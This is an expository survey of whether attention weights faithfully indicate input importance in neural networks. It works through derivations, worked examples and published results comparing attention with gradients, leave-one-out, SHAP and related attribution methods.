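For the simplest kind of network, a few lines of algebra show how the ranking of inputs by attention weight relates to their influence on the prediction. The network has one attention head, which averages the inputs, and a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the average by a fixed number and adds up the results. Classifying the average then gives the same result as classifying every input separately and averaging the outputs:

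F = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ

F is the network's output, positive for one class and negative for the other. yⱼ, here called the solo output, is what the network would output if j were its only input. In the film review, the solo outputs were the words' features.

The running example in this section has three inputs, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and solo outputs 1, 1 and −5. The output is F = 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the network narrowly predicts the positive class.

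### Raising a score and removing an input

One way to measure an input's influence is to raise its attention score slightly and watch F. Softmax then raises αⱼ at the rate αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) and lowers every other weight αₖ at the rate αⱼαₖ. Multiplying these changes by the solo outputs and adding them up gives

∂F/∂eⱼ = αⱼ(yⱼ − F)

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for networks that classify large sets of inputs, such as the thousands of patches in a microscope slide. An input's effect depends on its weight and on how far the output the network would give for that input alone is from the current output.

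Another way is to remove the input altogether. The remaining weights add up to 1 − αⱼ, and softmax divides each of them by that total so that they sum to one again. The new output is (F − αⱼyⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ), and subtracting F leaves

change in F on removing j = αⱼ(F − yⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ)

| Input | Attention weight | Solo output | Effect of raising the score | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.42 | −1.4 |
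| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −5 | −0.54 | +0.6 |

The order of the inputs is 1, 2, 3 by attention weight; 3, 1, 2 by the size of the score effect; and 1, 3, 2 by the size of the removal effect. Input 3 has the smallest weight but the largest score effect. It would never appear on a log-rescaled list, because min-max rescaling gives the smallest weight a value of 0.

The score effect differs from Jain and Wallace's gradient importance, which holds the attention weights fixed and therefore always ranks inputs in the same order as attention in this network. If the weights can change with an input's features, the gradient gains a second term, which is αⱼ(yⱼ − F) times the rate at which the features change the score. Holding the weights fixed leaves out this term, which is the part of the gradient that could make the two rankings differ.

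The removal formula also extends to larger networks. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, study models that describe images in words. They estimate how much the raw output for a word would drop if one attention head could no longer use certain parts of the image. Their formula replaces yⱼ with the rate at which the output changes as αⱼ changes, and F with the weighted average of those rates. It also covers the removal of a whole set R of inputs:

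drop ≈ Σ αⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ αⱼ), with both sums over the inputs in R

Here Gⱼ is the rate for input j and Ḡ is the average. In the linear network, Gⱼ = yⱼ and Ḡ = F, and the formula is exact. It was still very accurate in six image-description models, where ranking the heads by the estimate and by the drop after actual removal gave a rank correlation of at least 0.999 for a typical word. Wahba and colleagues measured that drop right after the layer in question, so the result does not cover the effect of later layers.

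They also blocked sets of heads from attending to the image and measured the effect on the final prediction. They chose the sets by several criteria, including how much attention weight a head put on the image. Blocking the heads chosen by attention weight had at most 37% of the effect of blocking those chosen by the formula, averaged over the models.

### When the measures agree

The removal effect is the score effect multiplied by −1/(1 − αⱼ). When attention is spread thinly over many inputs, this factor is close to −1 for all of them, so the two measures give nearly the same ranking. For an input with a weight of 0.9, the factor is −10.

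Ranking inputs by attention weight gives the same order as ranking them by removal effect or score effect if inputs with larger weights also have solo outputs at least as far from F. Inputs 1 and 2 in the example meet this condition because their solo outputs are equal, and input 1 ranks ahead of input 2 on every measure. When there are only two inputs, the removal effects are exactly proportional to the weights, but the score effects are equal in size because any weight that one input gains comes from the other.

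An input whose solo output equals F has no influence by either measure, however large its weight. If all the solo outputs are equal, redistributing attention cannot change F.

This explains why removing "slow" from the film review changed the prediction more than removing "film", even though "slow" had the smaller weight. The solo output of "slow" was −2, which is 3.35 away from the full output of 1.35, while that of "film" was 1, which is 0.35 away. Removing "film" makes the prediction more positive, although the word is mildly favourable, because its solo output was below the average and lowered it.

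The effects of removing inputs are not additive, either. Removing input 1 from the example lowers F by 1.4, and removing input 2 lowers it by 0.15. Removing both leaves only input 3 and lowers F by 5.4. When only one of the two is removed, the other partly compensates, so leave-one-out can understate the importance of inputs that carry the same evidence.

### Evidence for and against a class

Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show which class an input supports. In the example, they do not show that input 3 opposes the prediction. With more than two classes, the network still computes one set of weights, but each input has a separate solo output for every class, so an input can support one class and oppose another with the same weight.

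Chraki and colleagues tested this with sets of handwritten digits. A set belongs to class 1 if it contains an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contains both, and class 0 if it contains neither. An 8 is therefore evidence for classes 1 and 3 and against classes 0 and 2. They treated digits with high attention weights as supporting the class and digits with low weights as opposing it, and scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

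Standard attention scored 86.8 for supporting digits, against 30.6 for random weights. The average over supporting and opposing digits was 53.1, which implies a score of about 19 for opposing digits. Random weights scored about 32 on those. Low weights were probably worse than chance at identifying opposing digits because the network attends to 8s and 9s whichever class they support, and ignores the other digits.

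The missing information was available from the same network. When Chraki and colleagues ran it on each digit alone, which amounts to computing the solo outputs, the average score rose to 87.7. Their own method, which trains a second set of attention weights to produce a different prediction, reached 89.7. Solo outputs require almost no computation for a network with one attention layer and a linear classifier, so there is little reason to explain its predictions by weight alone.

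### Large weights on short vectors

In a transformer, the attention output is a vector that feeds into further layers, and there may be no simple solo output for a class. But the weights are still only one of two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for target i as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head makes from input j, after all its matrix multiplications. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight.

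Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, where short vectors largely cancelled out large weights, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

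BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but 0.06 with its attention weight, so the weights alone would not have shown this effect.

The norm also improved the grids that researchers since Bahdanau and colleagues have used to match source words with their translations. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, and then to the one with the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments fell from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The formula itself is a better argument for the norm than these results, because agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility.

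The norm has limitations too. Like the weight, it is never negative. It also doesn't account for direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both appear important even if they cancel out. A long vector may have no effect on the prediction if it points in a direction that doesn't change the classifier's output.

An input with a near-zero vector can also matter a great deal, because its weight is unavailable to the other inputs. Suppose one input has a weight of 0.9 and a solo output of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a solo output of 5. The first input adds nothing to the sum, and its norm is zero, but removing it raises F from 0.5 to 5 because the second input then receives all the weight. The norm misses this effect because it measures only what an input adds to the sum. A head that attends to the separator may depend on this effect to keep its output small.

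### Different weights with the same output

Different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output. Suppose three inputs have one-number value vectors of 0, 2 and 1. The weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give an output of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The weights 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The third input goes from the lowest weight to the highest, but the rest of the network receives the same output.

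Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved when different sets of attention weights give the same output. In a head with n inputs and value vectors with d entries, the weights can change without affecting the output if the changes add up to zero, so that the weights still sum to one, and each of the d entries of the weighted sum stays the same. These conditions give d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution when n is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so adding a small enough multiple of this solution keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output, and Brunner and colleagues call the weights non-identifiable.

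BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the problem arises for texts of more than 65 tokens. Keeping a single prediction F the same requires only one equation besides the one that fixes the sum of the weights, so three inputs are enough. In the running example, swapping the weights of inputs 1 and 2 gives input 2 clearly the largest weight and leaves F at 0.4.

Brunner and colleagues concluded that attention weights are not directly interpretable, which seems too strong if it rests on the proof alone. In each case the network computes one particular set of weights, which anyone can read. Sets of weights that give the same output can also imply different influences. With values of 0, 2 and 1, removing the first input raises the output by 0.82 under the first set of weights and by only 0.05 under the second. The proof does rule out the common inference that, because an input got most of the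 weight, the output would have been different with the weight elsewhere.

Brunner and colleagues proposed reading only the part of the attention that affects the output, which they call effective attention. They split the weights into two perpendicular parts and discard the one that makes no difference to the weighted sum. In the example, the effective attention is 0, 0.4 and 0.2 for both sets of weights.

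For BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention on texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs more from it as texts get longer. The large peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers disappears, as do the peaks on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. However, they point out that effective attention depends on text length and only removes weight that cancels out completely, without scaling the rest by the size of the vectors. On a short text, it would leave a large weight on a very short vector unchanged.

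Effective attention is also awkward to read as shares because, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes, some of the numbers may be negative or larger than 1. The paper recommends computing them for only part of a dataset if speed matters, since each of BERT's 144 heads needs a separate matrix decomposition. In the one-number example, effective attention is proportional to the values 0, 2 and 1 whatever weights the network computed, so it reveals more about the inputs than about where the network attended.

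Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to make the weights shares of a total again. Their "efficient attention" discards only changes that leave both the weighted sum and the total weight the same, so the remaining numbers sum to one. They argue that a faithful explanation has to support statements of the form "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different", and that efficient attention does so because each output of a head corresponds to only one set of numbers. In the example, both sets of weights become one third for each input.

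Efficient attention can be negative, though they also claim to prove that it never is. With values of 0, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it comes to 0.758, −0.092 and 0.333. These numbers sum to one and give the correct output of 0.15, but the second is negative, so it cannot be a share. Efficient attention is useful for identifying which attention patterns give the same head output, but it does not turn them into percentages of influence.

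Another reply is that a transformer may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. It computes its scores from queries and keys, so with short key vectors it can produce only a limited range of score patterns. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vector, which the proof by Brunner and colleagues had left out. Experiments on trained models can show how easily researchers can find alternative weights in practice.

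### Vectors that already mix several inputs

So far each input has had its own separate vector, but in most networks earlier layers mix the inputs before the attention layer averages them. The vector at the position of "film" then also contains information from "slow" and "lovely", so a large weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

Suppose an encoder processes two words, and the vector it produces at position 1 is 30% word 1 and 70% word 2. The vector at position 2 is 20% word 1 and 80% word 2. If the attention layer gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 and position 2 a weight of 0.1, the total share of word 1 is

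0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29

Word 2 accounts for the other 0.71, although its position received only a tenth of the attention.

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. For each vector inside the model, they computed how fast it changes with each original token and expressed the results as shares of the total. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors depended more on some other token than on their own. Most of the outside information came from nearby words. These shares are rough estimates because they come from gradients, which ignore the size of the inputs.

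A share of 10.7% is still well above an equal split, which would give each token less than 2% because the texts had 58 tokens on average. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors by applying a linear transformation and finding the nearest token in the same text. But a vector can identify its token this way even if it consists mostly of other information.

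The removal formula gives the effect of hiding a position from the attention layer after the encoder has finished. Because the encoder mixes information between positions, deleting the word from the text would also change the vectors at all the other positions, which would change the attention scores too. The two kinds of removal can therefore give different results for the same word.

When the mixing comes from an earlier attention layer, the total weights are products of weights from both layers. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, write this out for a two-layer network that classifies simulated arrangements of electrons on an 8-by-8 grid. The output at each grid site is the sum of four terms: the site's original features, information that arrives through the first layer only, information that arrives through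 the second layer only, and information that passes through both. The last term reaches site i from site k through every possible intermediate site j, with a weight of

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ αⱼₖ⁽¹⁾

where the raised numbers indicate the layer. The expansion is exact because they removed the nonlinear steps that a transformer normally has between attention layers. Even so, each term also contains the matrices that turn features into values, so the products of weights alone do not determine how much each site contributed. Researchers have developed several methods for tracing attention through deeper networks, which face the same difficulty.

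In a graph attention network (GAT), the first-layer weight on the edge from node j to node i applies only to j's own data. The second-layer weight applies to a vector that already includes data from j's neighbours, and if edges run both ways, i is one of those neighbours. An edge with a high second-layer weight may therefore mostly return to i what i passed to j in the first layer.

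## Do attention weights agree with other importance measures?

When an attention layer follows an encoder, its weights apply to vectors that already mix several words, so a word's weight can differ from its influence on the prediction. Jain and Wallace, who knew of no earlier formal test, examined how far the two differ in trained models by comparing attention weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out on twelve text datasets.

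### The experiment of 2019

In their models, an encoder turned each word into a vector, an attention layer averaged the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions. For comparison, they also trained models with a feed-forward encoder, which processes each word separately. They reported results for additive attention and found that scaled dot-product attention gave generally similar results.

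For each test text, they calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each of the two importance measures, then averaged over texts. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between predicted classes.

| Dataset | Average words | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Feed-forward, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
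| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
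| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI questions, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI questions, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that two measures put a little over two thirds of all pairs of words in the same order, compared with half for unrelated measures. Nearly all of these correlations were statistically significant on the IMDB reviews, but with thousands of pairs per review, this shows only that the correlations are not zero.

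Agreement was much higher with the feed-forward encoder, partly because it doesn't mix information between words, so a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. A BiLSTM does mix information between words, so the gradient also depends on the attention weights at other positions. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations.

### Why tau is low on long texts

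Tau counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a long text hardly matter. Suppose attention and another measure agree perfectly on the k most important of n words, including their order, and rank the remaining words in unrelated orders. Only pairs with at least one of the top k words then add to tau, and its expected value is

τ = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With k = 5, this is 0.45 for a text of 20 words and 0.06 for a text of 179. In both cases, the two measures give the same top five words. Softmax makes such cases common because it forces most of the weights in a long text to be tiny, and the order of tiny weights may have little to do with the prediction.

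Ties lower tau further. Suppose 129 of the 179 words have the same value under one measure, perhaps because the computer rounded their weights to zero or because removing them changes nothing. Then 8,256 of the 15,931 pairs are tied under that measure. They count neither for nor against agreement but stay in the denominator, so tau cannot exceed 0.48. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which raises the maximum in this example to 0.69.

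Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower tau, but gave two reasons to doubt that this explained their results. This noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher. It should have lowered the correlations for the feed-forward models too. Their figures for hospital records support this doubt, because tau was 0.4 and would have been around 0.005 if attention and gradients had agreed on only five words in a record of about 2,000.

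So the disagreement seems real, but it may mostly involve words that matter little to the prediction. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words. They did not test this, because it requires choosing how many words to compare and correlating two lists that may contain different words. That test would have been more useful to a practitioner who wants a short list of influential inputs.

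### How well the yardsticks agree with each other

Low agreement counts against attention only if the other measure is right. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, but they argued that poor agreement with both "ought to give pause to practitioners". With the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention, except on SNLI. Their correlation with each other was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than that between attention and gradients. Added to the averages in the table, these differences imply a tau of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between gradients and leave-one-out, which means that the two measures order between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs differently.

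Later work compared attention with more elaborate methods. *Order in the Court* (2021), a workshop paper, found that in most cases none of its methods agreed with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended that work and published the full figures. They used five methods besides attention:

- LIME hides random sets of words, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them.
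- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a blank input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, which averages a word's effect over all the combinations of other words that could be present. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

They applied these to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one number per word. The table shows averages of their results, leaving out the two pairs of methods in which one builds on the other.

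| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the others | BiLSTM: the others with one another | DistilBERT: attention with the others | DistilBERT: the others with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Question pairs (Quora) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
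| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, because there is little reason to expect a new method to match established methods that don't match each other. This is convincing for DistilBERT, where attention agreed with the other methods at least as well as they agreed with each other on all five datasets. But the argument doesn't apply to the BiLSTM on film reviews, which is much closer to what Jain and Wallace tested. The other methods agreed fairly well with each other there, and attention was the outlier. Even LIME, which uses no gradients, had correlations between 0.44 and 0.65 with the four gradient-based methods on these reviews.

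*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a paper on tabular, text and image data, suggests that explanation methods may disagree more as models become more complex. This is consistent with the difference between the two networks.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word, while SHAP measures the effect of its presence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, with the same stand-in for a missing input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP nearly meet this condition, yet their correlation on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18. At least one of them must have approximated that quantity poorly, unless they differed mainly on words with negligible values.

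Neely and colleagues also gave an example in which tau is misleading. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the coloured maps from the six methods highlight roughly the same words, but the average tau is 0.01. Shorter lists don't always remove the problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but their tau on those eight was 0.43, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

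*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) measures the overlap between two methods' lists of top words by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.31 for SHAP and LIME, but 0.19 for SHAP and a method that multiplies attention by gradients. For two lists of ten words, that is about five and three shared words. The attention-based method thus disagreed with SHAP on the top words too, although SHAP and LIME did not agree very well either.

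Neely and colleagues' last objection is that there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together signal a contradiction, it is unclear which is more important. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) gives an example from networks that plan vehicle routes. Three gradient-based methods highlighted different inputs, yet altering the input that each rated highest changed the network's decision almost equally often. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests, but the human check measures only plausibility.

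### Attention and information about the output

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked whether attention gives the most weight to the hidden states that carry the most information about the model's output. They used mutual information rather than other explanation methods. Mutual information is zero if two quantities are unrelated and rises the more one reveals about the other.

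One study ranked the hidden states of each test text by attention weight, then grouped the top-ranked states from all the texts, the second-ranked states, and so on. Within each group, it sorted the states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors and estimated the mutual information between cluster and output, which is how much knowing a state's cluster reveals about the output. If states with higher attention weights carry more information about the output, mutual information should be highest in the first group and fall with each later group. The study measured how closely the groups followed this order with a weighted version of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, in which mistakes near the top of the ranking count for more.

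Wen and colleagues tested three encoders with three kinds of attention on most of Jain and Wallace's datasets. The average tau was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for deep attention (which computes scores with a stack of several layers) and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. The highest average for any combination of encoder and attention was 0.92, for additive attention on a BiLSTM.

To test whether the attention layer itself learns to find the informative states, they retrained parts of that combination. When they kept the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and retrained everything else, tau fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. This is good evidence that additive attention learns to favour informative states.

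These correlations are not comparable with Jain and Wallace's. Wen and colleagues computed one tau per model after pooling all the texts, so the random variation in single texts largely averages out. A high value shows that the top-ranked state is usually informative, but not that it is the most informative one in a particular text. They also tested only the link between the hidden states and the output, and acknowledged that explaining a prediction would require linking the hidden states back to the words.

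Wen and colleagues also trained second models to imitate the first ones' predictions while distributing attention as differently as possible. On news articles, the distance between the two sets of weights reached 0.66 out of a maximum of 0.69, but tau fell by only 0.05. They took this as a sign of robustness. It also means that two models with nearly the same predictions can attend to very different positions and both pass the test, so passing it does not identify one set of words as the reason for the prediction.

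The ranking became unreliable when the attention weights were close together. Min-max rescaling hides how close they are. Replacing softmax with a variant that tends to produce more uneven weights left tau unchanged or higher in 85 of 99 models.

The result for dot-product attention does not apply directly to transformers. The classification tasks had no query, so Wen and colleagues scored each hidden state against a single trained vector, whereas a transformer computes a new query for every word in every layer.

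### Methods built to measure importance

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova say that people who read attention weights usually want to learn which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and that the person asking is implicitly a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods exist for this purpose. They typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Researchers who check attention against gradients could simply use the gradients instead.

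This argument doesn't require saliency methods to be perfect, and Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular one. They acknowledge problems with deletion tests and some saliency methods, and accept that attention can be useful for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster. Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. In interviews with 15 experts who explain language models and text classifiers, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that eight used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods, while attention came up only in passing.

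A direct test is to remove the inputs that each method rates highest and compare the effects. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, did this for BERT models that classify reviews and news. Methods based only on attention weights did notably worse than SHAP. Multiplying the weights by the positive gradients of the output with respect to them, and using only attention from BERT's classification token, gave results similar to SHAP's. The test favours SHAP somewhat, since SHAP also works by hiding inputs. Even so, the gap between plain and gradient-weighted attention supports Bastings and Filippova, because the improvement came from adding information about the output.

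Attention weights sometimes pass removal tests on their own. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) uses a graph attention network whose nodes are regions of an image. Removing the regions with the highest attention first reduced the network's confidence faster than removing regions at random, and removing those with the lowest attention first reduced it more slowly. This shows that the weights were better than chance, but the test did not compare them with gradients or any other importance measure.

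Such a result cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, found a rank correlation of 0.62 between attention and the effects of interventions in one test setting. In another setting, with the same attention mechanism, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. In that second setting, one branch of the network consistently drew attention even though removing it reduced the error rate.

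### Cost and access

The usual reply to Bastings and Filippova is that attention weights take little compute. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every word, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls computationally prohibitive. Bastings and Filippova answered in 2020 that a gradient takes one line of code, one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the derivatives). This seems decisive for the small classifiers in the debate, but less so for a large language model that produces thousands of sentences, each of which may need an explanation.

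Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the best version of the argument from cost. Their method, AT2, explains which parts of a prompt led a language model to write a given sentence. It gives every attention head h in every layer ℓ a coefficient θ, and scores a part s of the prompt as

score(s) = Σ θ(ℓ,h) · A(ℓ,h,s), summed over all layers and heads

where A is the attention that the head pays to s, averaged over the words of the generated sentence. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the sentence. Heads whose attention predicts the effect of removal get large coefficients. After that, explaining a new sentence requires no removals.

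Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions, and the reasoning of a DeepSeek model. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of all heads, and did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each example. The plain average did quite poorly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked nearly as well when its coefficients were learned from a general dataset as when they were learned from the task at hand.

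Software for large models often avoids storing attention weights to save memory, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Even then, it was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate model to each example takes at least 32 passes for similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its training compute after at most 2,000 explanations. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images.

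AT2 makes attention weights useful by using them to predict the effect of removing an input, and that effect remains the standard of importance. This claim differs from the one Jain and Wallace disputed, because the weights predict influence only after AT2 has learned which attention heads to rely on. A user who accepts removal effects as a measure of importance can trust AT2 about as far as it predicts them, and any objection to that measure also applies to AT2.

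Ease of access is a weaker argument for attention. Both attention and gradients require access to the model's internals, while LIME and some forms of SHAP need only its outputs. Users of a closed commercial model can't read its attention, and the attention of a similar open model may be a poor substitute. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that language models attended to much the same words, with squared correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 for average attention, but differed in which words changed their output when removed. It also found that different summaries of the same model's attention could give nearly unrelated rankings, with squared correlations of at most 0.054 between attention rollout and the average or maximum attention weight.

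## Changing the weights of a trained model

Comparing attention weights with gradients or leave-one-out scores does not show which measure is right. A more direct test is to change the attention weights. The researcher runs a trained model on a text, replaces its attention weights with different ones while keeping the encoded vectors and the final classifier fixed, and records how much the prediction changes. If the model made its prediction because it attended to certain words, attending to other words should change the prediction.

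### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace did this in the second half of their 2019 paper, using the same models and datasets as before. For each test text, they shuffled the weights among the words at random 100 times. They measured the change in the output after each shuffle with the total variation distance (TVD),

TVD = ½ Σ |new probability − old probability|, summed over the classes

and took the median of the 100 values. With two classes, the TVD is simply the change in the probability of either class.

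For many texts, the median change in the prediction was small, even when one word had a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, attention was concentrated on the word "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, so the predicted probability drops when attention moves away from them. The record of a patient without diabetes has no such words, so most positions in it probably lead to the same output, and it hardly matters which of them get the weight.

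A small change in the output after shuffling can therefore mean that the vectors are alike, and the mixing in a BiLSTM tends to make them alike. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this explanation. It modified the recurrent encoder to make the vectors at different positions less alike, and shuffling the weights then changed the outputs significantly.

### Very different weights with nearly the same output

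Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ αⱼ ln(αⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ βⱼ ln(βⱼ/mⱼ), with mⱼ = (αⱼ + βⱼ)/2

It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no input has weight in both.

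The earlier example with solo outputs of 1, 1 and −5 shows how the two distances can differ. The table converts the network's output F to a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−F)).

| Weights | JSD from the original | Probability of the positive class | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (original) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
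| almost 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |

The decision reverses if a tenth of the attention is moved to the third input. Moving nearly all of the first input's weight to the second has no effect, because those two inputs each produce the same output on their own. The search looks for weights like those in the last row.

Formally, it looks for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

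on the condition that each set changes the output by a TVD of at most ε. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards variety among the alternatives. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, they replaced the condition with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε, and then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that met the condition.

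For many texts, the largest JSD was close to 0.69, the highest possible value. In the review with "waste", the alternative weights highlighted "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. A large weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Diabetes was again the exception. The largest JSD was low when the model predicted the disease and high when it did not.

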